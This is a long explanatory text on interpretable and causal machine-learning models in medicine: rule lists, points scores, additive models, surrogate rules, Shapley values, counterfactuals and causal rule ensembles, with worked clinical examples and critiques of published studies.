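A decision tree is a flowchart in which the clinician compares one input with a cut-off, follows the matching branch to the next comparison, and ends at a leaf that gives the share of similar past patients who had the outcome. To fit a tree, the usual algorithm tries every input and cut-off and keeps the split that best separates patients who had the outcome from those who did not. It then repeats this within each group. Because it never revisits an earlier split, a poor first choice affects every split below it, and a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree.

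A rule list is a tree with a single trunk. The clinician reads from the top and stops at the first line that fits. An invented list for the heart-failure patient might be:

1. If the patient had three or more admissions in the past year and has poor kidney function, her risk of return is 34%.
2. Otherwise, if she had three or more admissions, it is 27%.
3. Otherwise, if she has poor kidney function and is over 80, it is 22%.
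4. Otherwise, it is 11%.

The 74-year-old fits the first line, so her risk is 34% and a nurse visits her. If the laboratory mixed up her blood sample and her kidneys are healthy, she drops to the second line, where her risk is 27%, still above the hospital's threshold of 25%. If her kidney result is right but her doctor discounts two admissions for a broken wrist, she drops to the last line and gets no visit. Discounting them is the doctor's own judgement, since the algorithm counted admissions of every kind when it set the percentages. Her diuretic dose is not on the list, so it cannot have affected the result.

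Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, fitted a real list to the insurance records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Within a year of the diagnosis, 14% had a stroke. The algorithm could choose from 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, plus age and sex, and produced this list:

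| First line that fits | Risk of stroke within a year |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder (a sign of an earlier stroke) | 47.8% |
| Transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Blocked or narrowed neck artery, without tissue death | 15.8% |
| Altered consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Everyone else | 8.7% |

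Each percentage applies only to patients who fit none of the lines above it. The 4.6% is therefore the risk for people aged 70 or under with none of the listed conditions, and a 65-year-old who has had a mini-stroke may be at much higher risk.

To fit the list, Letham and colleagues first collected every condition, and every pair of conditions, that at least 10% of the patients had. This gave them about 2,200 candidate lines. They then gave each possible list a probability that depended on how well it fitted the recorded strokes and on how short it was. The program started from a random list and repeatedly moved, added or removed a line, spending most of its time on the more probable lists. After at least 50,000 steps, they picked the most probable list of typical length. The risk on each line is close to the share of patients reaching it who had a stroke:

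$$\text{risk}=\frac{\text{strokes}+1}{\text{patients}+2}$$

Letham and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who had a stroke than to one who did not. Their list scored 0.756 on patients not used for fitting. Two standard tree algorithms each scored 0.704, and CHADS₂, a score that doctors already use for these patients, scored 0.721. A random forest, which averages many trees, scored 0.774. Averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists raised the AUC by 0.019, to 0.775, but they described the result as "no longer interpretable".

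### Points scores

CHADS₂ is a points score. A panel of experts chose its items and gave one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. Yearly stroke risk rises from 1.9% for a patient with no points to 18.2% for one with all six.

Developers who want to learn the points from data often fit a logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers. Rounding can turn several small but useful weights into zeros. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, search the whole numbers directly instead. Their algorithm looks for the points that minimise

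$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\bigr)+C\times(\text{number of inputs with points})$$

Here $s_i$ is patient $i$'s total, including a fixed starting value, and $y_i$ is 1 if the patient had the outcome and −1 if not. The first part is large when the total points strongly to the wrong outcome, and the second penalises longer scores. Searching over whole numbers is much harder than ordinary fitting, but the algorithm can often prove that no other score within the same limits fits the training data better.

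Ustun and Rudin applied it with Massachusetts General Hospital to 5,427 recordings of brain activity from intensive-care patients, 12.5% of whom had a seizure in the next 24 hours. The resulting score, 2HELPS2B, has six items. Brief rhythmic discharges count for two points. Earlier seizures and four other features of the recording count for one each. The doctor adds up the points and reads the risk from a table:

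| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | over 95% |

A patient with earlier seizures and brief rhythmic discharges has three points and a risk of 50%. The doctor can see that the risk would be 27% without the earlier seizures.

The hospital's doctors then asked for a version with at most four inputs, so that they would have fewer patterns to look for. The AUC fell from 0.819 to 0.801. A five-input version reached 0.816, but the doctors rejected it because the extra input took too long to check. Rounding methods under the same limits reached at most about 0.75, which could easily have convinced the doctors that any short score would perform poorly.

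Because 2HELPS2B is easy to use, it can spread to patients and purposes it wasn't built for. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, evaluated it on 670 routine recordings. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines how the score relates to two other outcomes, recovery of consciousness and death in hospital. Each new use needs its own validation, even though the score is easy to read.

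### One curve per input

Points scores and rule lists cut age and blood results into a few bands. An additive model keeps the full range and draws a curve for each input:

$$g(\text{risk})=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, $g$ turns the risk into log-odds, a scale on which contributions can be added without taking the risk below 0% or above 100%. The clinician reads the height of the age curve at the patient's age and the height of the kidney curve at her kidney result, then adds both to the starting value $\beta_0$. As *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) explains, developers usually shift each curve so that its average height across patients is zero. The height then equals the input's Shapley value on the log-odds scale, if the software fills in missing inputs independently. Unlike the Shapley value alone, the curve also shows how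 the score would change if the input rose or fell.

*InterpretML* (2019) describes a common way to fit the curves, the Explainable Boosting Machine. The algorithm cycles through the inputs many times, making a very small correction to one curve at a time, so that the order of the inputs does not matter. It can add a few pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, and it draws each pair as a heat map. The curves can reveal patterns that doctors would reject, as in a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk. But a model with forty inputs has forty curves, too many to keep in mind at once.

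### Copying an opaque model with rules

If a hospital already uses an opaque model, a developer can fit a surrogate tree to it. The developer runs the model on data from several thousand patients, then fits a decision tree that predicts the model's outputs rather than the patients' outcomes.

Fidelity is the share of cases in which a rule agrees with the model. *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a single rule as $s'/s$, where $s$ is the number of patients who meet the rule's conditions and $s'$ is the number of those patients whom the rule and the model classify the same way. At 90% fidelity across 1,000 patients, 100 patients get a rule that contradicts the model's output.

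Extracted rules with 90% fidelity disagree with the original model on 100 of every 1,000 patients, and those 100 may be the patients who matter most. For example, if the model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as high-risk, the rule "nobody is at high risk" has 90% fidelity but disagrees with the model about every flagged patient. Developers should therefore report fidelity separately for flagged and unflagged patients.

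Even perfect fidelity does not show that an extracted rule is faithful to the model, because the rule can produce the same outputs from different inputs. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example from criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a secret score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the linear model could have used race to approximate a score calculated without it.

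An anchor is a rule that covers only cases like one particular patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who devised LIME, proposed anchors two years later. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds facts about the patient, such as "three or more admissions". For each candidate rule, it generates altered patients who share those facts but differ in other ways, and runs the model on them. The rule's precision is the share of these altered patients who get the same output as the original:

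$$\text{precision}(A)=P\bigl(f(z)=f(x)\mid z\text{ satisfies }A\bigr)$$

The algorithm stops when a rule's precision exceeds a target, often 95%, with sufficient statistical confidence, and it favours rules that apply to more patients. For the heart-failure patient, an anchor might be "if a patient has three or more admissions and poor kidney function, the model's output is above the threshold, with 96% precision". The 96% describes the model's output, not how often such patients return to hospital. It also depends on how the software generates the altered patients, a problem that anchors share with SHAP and LIME.

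A set of extracted rules can be long. Umbrico and colleagues worked with neural networks that predict arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer, from which an algorithm had extracted 301 rules. They warn that doctors and patients may not fully understand these rules, so they calculated how often each factor, such as body mass index, appeared in the rules that applied to a patient, and presented the results as a ranking. Both extracting the rules and summarizing them as a ranking could lose information.

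### Rules from inside a network

In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) extract rules from a network's internal numbers. The network condenses each patient's record into 16 to 128 numbers before making a prediction. A decision tree fitted to these numbers produces rules such as "if the fifth number is above 0.44 and the eleventh is at most −0.21, the patient is diabetic". Doctors could not use such a rule, so the researchers translate it. They use slopes and attention weights, which show how strongly the network draws on each input, to find the five inputs that most affect the numbers in the rule. They then fit a tree with at most two levels that uses those five inputs to predict which patients meet the original rule.

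They scored each rule by the average of two shares: the patients with the predicted diagnosis whom the rule picks out, and the other patients whom it leaves out. (They call this AUROC, but it is balanced accuracy, on which a coin toss scores 0.5.) Three of their examples are:

| Data | Translated rule | Rule mined directly from the inputs | Rule on internal numbers | Translated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
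| Diabetes, 768 women | Glucose above 127.5 mg/dL and body mass index above 29.8: diabetic | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Diabetes, 253,680 survey records | Body mass index above 30 and high blood pressure: diabetic | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Heart disease, 303 patients | Maximum heart rate above 149 and ST depression of at most 1.4: disease present | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

On average, the translated rules beat rules mined directly from the inputs on five of six datasets. The method is therefore a promising way to find short rules, but the scores also show that it explains the network poorly. A translation that agreed with the original rule on every patient would have the same score. For the heart-disease rule, the score falls from 0.99 to 0.73, so the two versions must disagree on at least a quarter of the patients with the disease or a quarter of those without it. The diabetes translations score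 higher than the originals, so they must differ too. Lotfian Delouee and colleagues describe the translated rules as independently trained trees, not approximations of the network, and they don't report fidelity.

The heart-disease rule also appears to be backwards. ST depression is a change in the heart tracing that can mean the heart muscle is short of blood, and Padmanabhan and colleagues note that greater ST depression and a lower maximum heart rate both point towards disease. A truly reversed rule should score below 0.5, so the labels for sick and healthy patients may have been swapped in the data. A cardiologist could quickly spot the problem in the translated rule, but not in the version written in internal numbers.

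### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop both the stroke list and the seizure score, thinks developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Her 2019 essay in *Nature Machine Intelligence* remains the best-known argument for this view.

One of her premises is that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model in every case, the hospital could discard the model and keep the explanation. This is convincing for a surrogate tree, which is built to copy the model, but less convincing for a counterfactual explanation, which has a different purpose and which a developer can confirm by running the model once.

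Rudin then argues that people cannot know which explanations are wrong. If a tenth are wrong, a doctor has no reason to trust any particular one, or the model behind it. Software could reduce this problem by comparing the rule's output with the model's for each patient and withholding the rule when they differ. But the remaining rules could still name the wrong inputs, as the COMPAS example shows.

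A correct explanation may also leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Each map shows where the network found its evidence, but a reader cannot tell from either why the photograph should be labeled a husky rather than a flute.

Rudin also considers people who have to combine a score with facts the model lacks. COMPAS does not account for how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. Complicated models also make data-entry mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 items, and if clerks got 1% of them wrong, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error. A hospital model that takes its inputs automatically from the record avoids typing errors at that stage, but not errors already in the record.

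These objections would matter less if opaque models were much more accurate. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs such as age, diagnoses and blood results. She argues that a limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably includes a simple model. This is a reason to look for a simple model but does not guarantee that one exists for a given disease.

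The health data mostly support Rudin, though the simpler models were slightly less accurate. The random forest beat the stroke list by 0.018, so in 1,000 pairs of one patient who had a stroke and one who did not, it would rank about 18 more pairs correctly. A logistic regression with about 26 inputs beat the six-item seizure score by 0.026. Rudin worked on both studies, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) reports that Caruana and colleagues found that additive models with pairs of inputs compete with random forests and neural networks when there is a moderate number of meaningful inputs. Rudin adds that analysts who can read a model find and correct errors in the data, which may improve accuracy more than a complex algorithm would.

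She proposes a rule that nobody may deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. The rule's effect would depend heavily on the meaning of "equally", since a regulator who took it literally would allow the random forest for stroke. Her weaker proposal, that sellers of opaque models must also report the accuracy of interpretable ones, would avoid this problem by letting a hospital decide whether a gain of 0.018 is worth the loss of interpretability.

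The argument is weakest for images and text, where no short rule over the raw inputs comes close to matching a large network. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 inputs, none of which means anything alone. A rule about the brightness of one pixel would fail if the patient stood slightly further to the left. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but a rule based on the word "pneumonia" in a clinical note would also pick up "no sign of pneumonia".

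Rudin accepts that short rules over pixels make no sense, and offers prototype networks as another kind of readable model. A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head resembles the head of a known sparrow. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they come from, and the comparisons are part of the calculation. However, the network measures similarity with internal numbers that nobody can read. A radiologist could see that it matched a shadow in one lung to a shadow in another, but not whether the match rested on shape, brightness or a flaw in the scanner. Her evidence in the essay also comes from bird photographs, not scans.

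### A readable tree from Wuhan

Early in the pandemic, Yan, Zhang and colleagues, a team led from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, built a decision tree to predict which COVID-19 patients would die. They released a first version of the paper as *A machine learning-based model for survival prediction in patients with severe COVID-19*, and the journal article followed in 2020 as *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*. The tree uses three blood test results: lactic dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases; lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell; and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. The team chose these using the records of 485 patients and reported that the tree predicted deaths more than 10 days ahead with over 90% accuracy.

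The tree is so readable that an overworked doctor could learn it in a minute. A high LDH alone identified most of the patients who needed immediate attention. Doctors would probably find the tree plausible, because they already knew that LDH rises when pneumonia damages the lungs.

But she could not tell from the tree how the team had chosen the blood samples. Most patients had several, and the team fitted the tree to the last one, which for many who died would have been taken when they were already gravely ill. A doctor who wants to sort patients on arrival has only the first sample. The tree also doesn't show how full the Wuhan hospital was or how sick patients were on arrival, and both affect how many patients with a given LDH die.

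Doctors elsewhere soon tested the tree on their own patients. A team in New York concluded that it had limited clinical utility, and a French team found that it had limited applicability in intensive care. The tree was simple enough that any hospital with the three blood results could easily test it by applying the published cut-offs, without asking for the software.

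## When a model's rule is a causal claim

A hospital that confirmed the Wuhan cut-offs on its own patients would know that a high LDH predicts death, but not whether lowering a patient's LDH would save him. Lowering it almost certainly wouldn't, because the enzyme leaks from tissue that is already damaged. Anyone who can run the model can study what caused its output by changing an input and recording the new score. What causes the patient's outcome is a separate causal question, and running the model can't answer it because entering a different LDH value changes nothing in the patient's body.

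*Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from the British research hub CHAI, describes how a doctor might mistake an explanation of a model's output for an explanation of the patient's condition. An alert flags a patient for sepsis, and the explanation lists low blood pressure as the top factor. The doctor concludes that sepsis has made the pressure drop, which is plausible and urgent, but the attribution shows only that the model used the pressure. The post also shows a brain scan that a model correctly classified as cancer. A tool called ReX, which looks for parts of an image that are enough to produce the model's answer, highlighted the eyeball, which caused the output but clearly didn't cause the tumour.

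The confusion is harder to spot when the input is a blood test or a drug. Even *The Causal Plausibility Decision in Healthcare* (Rajput, Kaltoft and Dowie, 2022), a paper about when to treat a link as causal, describes SHAP results as information about "what the program has found to cause what".

### A drug that looks dangerous

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same infection, half of them severely ill. Its doctors gave a drug to most of the severe cases and few of the mild ones.

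| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 severe patients | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| 1,000 mild patients | 6 of 200 (3%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| All 2,000 | 246 of 1,000 (24.6%) | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) |

If patients of equal severity are otherwise alike, the drug lowers the risk of death in both severity groups. Yet treated patients die more than twice as often overall, because four-fifths of them were severely ill before treatment. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

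A model with no severity input will predict a risk of 24.6% for treated patients and 11.2% for untreated patients. The average is 17.9%, so SHAP attributes an extra 6.7 points of risk to the drug for a treated patient. A developer who distrusts attributions and queries the model directly will find that switching the drug from yes to no lowers the predicted risk by 13.4 points. Both results describe the model accurately, but a doctor who relied on them to withhold the drug from a severely ill patient would raise that patient's risk from 30% to 40%.

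The scores may still be useful. As long as doctors keep prescribing as before, about a quarter of treated patients will die, and a manager can use that figure to plan intensive-care beds. The model fails only when someone uses it to decide who gets the drug, because that changes the prescribing pattern it learned from. Treatment could have distorted what the pneumonia model learned about asthma in a similar way.

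*Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that predict whether part of an inflamed gallbladder has died. One model, developed on 897 patients at a single hospital, uses seven inputs, including low potassium or sodium in the blood, and has a web page that shows how much each input contributed to the prediction. It ranked patients by risk very well in a later group from the same hospital. A surgeon might wonder whether correcting low potassium would protect the gallbladder. The model provides no evidence either way, since a severe illness with vomiting could lower potassium without the low potassium harming the gallbladder. Wang and colleagues say the finding still needs to be checked against the biology of the disease.

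### Causal diagrams and their assumptions

A causal diagram makes the missing knowledge explicit. It has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In the drug example, arrows run from severity to the drug, from severity to death, and from the drug to death. Severity is therefore a confounder, and the diagram shows how to remove its influence: compare patients of equal severity, then average over the severity of all patients. In symbols,

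$$P(\text{death}\mid do(t))=\sum_s P(\text{death}\mid t,s)\,P(s)$$

Here $t$ is the treatment and $s$ the severity. The notation $do(t)$, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that someone sets the treatment to $t$ rather than observing it. Half of all patients are severely ill, so the death rate would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 3%, or 16.5%, if everyone got the drug, and 22% if nobody did. The drug's average causal effect is therefore a reduction of 5.5 percentage points. The raw figure of 24.6% comes from the same sum with $P(s\mid t)$ in place of $P(s)$, which gives the severe patients' death rate a weight of 80%, their share of the treated group.

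The records alone don't show that this is the right calculation. Suppose doctors had instead recorded severity a week after treatment, and the drug itself had turned mild cases into severe ones. The same 2,000 records would then be consistent with a drug that increases deaths, and if treated and untreated patients had been alike at the start, the raw difference of 13.4 points would be its true effect. For the same reason, adding every available input to a model doesn't solve the problem of confounding. If a drug works by lowering a fever, and the model also includes the patient's temperature two days after the first dose, the model may attribute the drug's entire benefit to the lower temperature.

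An analyst who wants to read a difference between treated and untreated patients as an effect has to make several assumptions:

- **No unmeasured confounding:** the records contain enough of the shared causes of treatment and outcome to make the patients comparable.
- **Positivity:** every kind of patient had some chance of either option. If doctors had treated all the severe cases, there would be no untreated ones to compare them with.
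- **Consistency:** "the drug" means the same thing for everyone who gets it.
- **No interference:** one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. A vaccine would break this assumption, because it also protects the neighbours.

Analysts can partly check positivity by counting patients, but they can't tell from the records which variables are missing. In *Causal AI in Cardiac Arrhythmia*, AbuBaha, Aldwaik and colleagues (2026) note that causal diagrams depend on prior knowledge and can miss hidden confounders. Some algorithms try to learn the diagram's arrows from data by testing which variables become independent once others are known. These algorithms need strong assumptions that biology often violates, so AbuBaha and colleagues recommend combining them with knowledge of mechanisms. Rajput and colleagues go further and endorse a reviewer's complaint that Pearl never says where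 the diagrams should come from. That complaint is fair for any particular diagram, but an analyst who refuses to draw one still makes the same assumptions in a less visible form.

### Causal and asymmetric Shapley values

Diagrams can also change how software calculates an attribution. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the output for a group $S$ of known inputs as

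$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

The software fills in the missing inputs with the values they would probably take if someone had set the known ones. Setting an input therefore changes the values filled in for its effects but not for its causes.

Suppose the hospital adds severity to its model, which now gives the four correct risks of 30%, 40%, 3% and 4%. A severely ill patient on the drug has a score of 30%, or 12.1 points above the average. The methods divide those points as follows:

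| How the software handles missing inputs | Drug | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Fills them in independently | −3.2 | +15.3 |
| Fills them in from matching patients | +2.35 | +9.75 |
| Causal Shapley values | −1.7 | +13.8 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | −2.0 | +14.1 |

Filling in missing values from matching patients makes the drug look harmful, even though the model now includes severity and the drug lowers every score. When only the drug is known, the software treats the patient as probably severe, because most treated patients were, and the output rises to 24.6%. Causal Shapley values avoid this because giving someone a drug doesn't make her illness severe, so the chance that it is severe stays at 50% and the output is 16.5%. Revealing severity does change the chance that she received the drug, since doctors treat 80% of severe cases. Heskes and colleagues can therefore split severity's 13.8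 points into a direct effect of plus 15.3 and an indirect effect of minus 1.5, which arises because severe patients are more likely to get a helpful drug.

Frye and colleagues proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which use only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so here severity always comes first. Heskes and colleagues object that the method, which still fills in missing inputs from matching patients, can't tell a shared cause from mutual influence. For example, a model might predict hours of sleep from sleep apnoea, in which breathing stops repeatedly at night, and ignore obesity. If a genetic predisposition causes both conditions and neither affects the other, obesity should get no credit, but the asymmetric method gives it some. Adding an arrow of zero strength to the diagram can also change the results abruptly. In one example with two interchangeable inputs, such an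 arrow changes their values from a quarter each to zero for one and a half for the other.

Janzing and colleagues, who favour independent filling, reject the premise. They distinguish the patient's real features from the numbers entered into the program. Entering "severe" doesn't prompt any doctor to prescribe a drug. They argue that the only causal fact that matters is that the inputs determine the output, so the software needs no diagram of the disease. Heskes and colleagues reply that this hides root causes, such as a genetic marker that acts through other inputs. The disagreement continues, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) says in its subtitle that feature importance "Needs Causal Context". Independent filling is still better for showing what the program uses, but causal Shapley values are more useful for tracing how a patient came to have a high score, provided the diagram is right.

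Neither approach shows what treatment would do. The drug's true effect on this patient is a reduction of 10 points, from 40% to 30%, but no row of the table contains that number because each value compares her with some mixture of treated and untreated patients. If doctors had treated every severe case, the asymmetric value would be zero, however well the drug worked. For the original model, which had no severity input, causal Shapley values would still assign the drug +6.7 points, because they too explain the model's output without correcting the model.

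### Why a lower score need not mean better health

A counterfactual explanation seems closer to advice, since it describes a change that would lead to a different result. The software looks for an altered patient $x'$ who is as similar as possible to the real one but falls on the other side of the threshold $c$:

$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')<c$$

The distance $d$ measures how much has changed. Developers can rule out impossible changes, such as a lower age, and make difficult ones count for more.

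With a threshold of 20%, the model without severity would give a treated patient the short explanation that her score would have been below the threshold without the drug. This is correct about the model, but withholding the drug because of it could kill her. Other changes would lower a score without affecting health. If a model uses body temperature, paracetamol will lower the score without treating the infection. The heart-failure patient can't undo two hospital admissions, and a hospital that avoided the third by turning her away would have improved her score but probably made her condition worse.

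Another weakness, Heskes and colleagues point out, is that these methods usually treat inputs as independent, although changing one may change another. Suppose a score falls by one point for every 2 kg of weight lost and by one point for every 4-unit drop in blood pressure. A patient needs to lower her score by 6 points, and the software recommends losing 12 kg. But if each kilogram lost also lowers her blood pressure by one unit, losing 8 kg would be enough, with 4 points from the weight and 2 from the pressure. To find that answer, the software would have to include the effect of weight on blood pressure. To know whether losing 8 kg would also make her healthier, a doctor needs evidence that weight and blood pressure cause the disease, and that the proposed way of losing weight has the expected effect.

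### Searching for rules about effects

Researchers who want causal rules can search for them directly, by modelling the effect of a treatment instead of the risk of an outcome. Bargagli-Stoffi, Cadei and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Rule Ensemble*, do this with a method that describes the effect for a person with characteristics $x$ as

$$\tau(x)=\bar\tau+\sum_m \alpha_m r_m(x)$$

Here $\bar\tau$ is the average effect. Each rule $r_m$ equals 1 for people who meet its conditions and 0 for everyone else, and $\alpha_m$ is the amount the rule adds. For the infection drug, the average effect is −5.5 points. A rule for severe cases adds −4.5 and a rule for mild cases adds +4.5, so the effect is −10 points in severe cases and −1 point in mild cases.

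Nobody can observe a person's own effect, because she either gets the treatment or doesn't, so the method has to estimate it. The steps are:

1. Split the records at random into a discovery half and an inference half (the two parts need not be equal).
2. In the discovery part, estimate each person's effect from the outcomes of similar treated and untreated people.
3. Fit many decision trees to these estimated effects, and turn every branch into a candidate rule.
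4. Repeat the selection on many random subsamples, and keep only the rules that survive in a large share of them.
5. In the inference part, estimate everyone's effect afresh and use a regression to calculate how much each surviving rule adds, with a margin of error.

Splitting the records keeps a rule from being confirmed by the same chance pattern that produced it. Using many trees deals with the instability of a single tree, which may also merge two separate influences into one rule.

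Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues ran simulations with 2,000 people in which two groups had opposite treatment effects that averaged to zero. All six versions of the method found both rules once the effects were three times as large as the random variation in the outcome, though two versions still added false ones. Few medical treatments have effects that large. The simulated effects also followed short rules, the form the method looks for, so it may do less well where effects change gradually with age or dose.

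### Air pollution and older Americans

Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues applied the method to 35.3 million people aged 65 or over in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme. The "treatment" was living in a postcode where fine particles in 2010 and 2011 averaged more than 12 micrograms per cubic metre, the national limit at the time. The outcome was death between 2012 and 2016. They adjusted for age, sex, race and eligibility for Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and for local conditions such as income, education, weather and smoking rates.

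They report that pollution above the limit raised mortality by 16.2% in the Northeast, 14.9% in the West, 7.1% in the Midwest and 2.3% in the South. By their definition of an effect, these are percentage points, so the first figure would mean about 16 extra deaths per 100 people in five years. An increase that large is hard to believe, because roughly a fifth of Americans over 65 die in any five years. Their phrase "higher risk of dying" could also mean a relative increase, which would amount to far fewer extra deaths.

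The rules describe which people were affected more or less than the average for their region. People below the median age were less affected in the Northeast, Midwest and West, as were women in the West. People not eligible for Medicaid were more affected in the Northeast and West, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had mostly found greater harm in marginalised groups. They suggest survival bias may be part of the reason, since some of the most vulnerable people could have died before 65. The text and the chart are inconsistent about whether one of the rules about race applies to the South or the West.

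These rules describe whom pollution harms, so changing whether someone meets a rule's condition may not change the harm. Moving someone onto Medicaid, for example, would not necessarily protect her lungs. Many of the rules are also too broad to direct resources. The Medicaid rule covers 87% of the Northeast sample, and a rule for white people in the Midwest covers 91% of the sample there.

The margins of error are tiny (16.1% to 16.3% in the Northeast), but they reflect only chance variation, which almost disappears with millions of people. Confounding doesn't shrink as the sample grows. The data had smoking rates for counties but not individuals, and the researchers reduced age and local income to "high" or "low". If they used the same two categories for adjustment, a 76-year-old and a 95-year-old might be treated as the same age.

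### Rules that assign a treatment

A treatment rule goes one step further and states what to do for each patient. It can be as short as a list of two lines: give the drug if the illness is severe, otherwise don't. An algorithm can learn such lists or trees much as it learns predictive ones, but it has to choose the rule that would lead to the best outcomes if doctors followed it. A common estimate of the death rate under a rule $d$ is

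$$\hat V(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{\mathbf{1}[t_i=d(x_i)]}{P(t_i\mid x_i)}\,y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ died. The sum includes only patients whose actual treatment $t_i$ agreed with the rule, and counts each of them more heavily the rarer that treatment was among similar patients. For the two-line list, the 240 deaths among treated severe patients count as 300, because doctors treated only 80% of severe cases. The 32 deaths among untreated mild patients count as 40. The estimate is 340 deaths in 2,000 patients, or 17%.

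The doctors' actual choices used the same 1,000 courses of the drug and led to 358 deaths, so the list would save 18 lives. Treating everyone would reduce the deaths to 330 but take twice as many courses, and in mild cases side effects could outweigh a benefit of one percentage point. An algorithm can account for the extra courses and side effects if someone decides how much they matter.

Sorting patients by predicted risk would have produced the same list here, because the sickest patients benefited most. That won't always happen. If the hospital also had patients so ill that 90% died with or without the drug, a risk model would rank them first, but a treatment rule would not give them the drug. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues say the next step for their method, which so far only describes how effects vary, is to produce treatment rules. They suggest a few short rules for public policy and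 longer, more specific ones for treating individual patients.

### What would verify a causal rule

A randomised trial can verify such a rule, but accuracy on new patients can't, because the misleading model of the drug would predict deaths just as well at any hospital with the same prescribing habits. If patients are given the drug at random, severe cases divide evenly between the two groups, and we would expect about 16.5% of treated patients to die, compared with 22% of untreated patients. To check that severe patients benefit more, researchers have to compare the drug's effect in severe patients with its effect in the others. If these subgroups are the same size, the difference between the two effects has about twice the margin of error of the overall effect, so measuring it as precisely takes about four times as many patients. A trial could instead assign some doctors to follow the list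 and others to decide as usual, which would test the whole rule, including whether doctors follow it.

Researchers can't assign older people to breathe polluted air for two years, so rules about pollution need other evidence. One source is a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to people's health changes their exposure. In *The Mortality and Medical Costs of Air Pollution*, Deryugina, Heutel and colleagues (2019) use changes in wind direction, which can carry pollution to a town regardless of its residents' income or smoking habits. They also use machine learning to look for differences in the effect among Medicare patients. They assume that, after accounting for factors such as temperature, the wind affects deaths only through pollution. Because the wind changes often, this method is better suited to studying short exposures than the years of exposure that Bargagli-Stoffi and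 colleagues' rules are based on.

Another check is to repeat the analysis with different methods. Wu, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the impact of long-term exposure to fine particulate matter on mortality*, applied five approaches to 16 years of data from 68.5 million Medicare enrollees. They report strong evidence that long-term exposure causes deaths, "under a set of causal inference assumptions". This supports the claim that pollution kills older people, but not the particular rules about who is most vulnerable. If several methods adjust for the same recorded variables, the same missing variable can make them all wrong.

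A sensitivity analysis measures how influential a missing variable would have to be to overturn the result. In one version, described by Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues, each person's true odds of treatment can differ from the estimated odds by up to a factor $\Lambda$. If $\Lambda$ is 1, nothing is missing. The analyst raises it until the range of possible effects includes zero. In the drug example without severity, every patient appears to have had even odds of treatment, but severe patients really had odds of 4 to 1 and mild ones 1 to 4. With $\Lambda=4$, the range of possible effects would include the true one, that the drug saves lives. The analyst still has to judge whether a fourfold error is likely, which takes knowledge of how doctors prescribe.

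Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues do not report such an analysis for their pollution rules. They cite an earlier single-tree study of similar data, in which most subgroups held up, and suggest that theirs might too. Until someone tests that, the rules are better treated as hypotheses about who is vulnerable than as a basis for deciding whom to protect.

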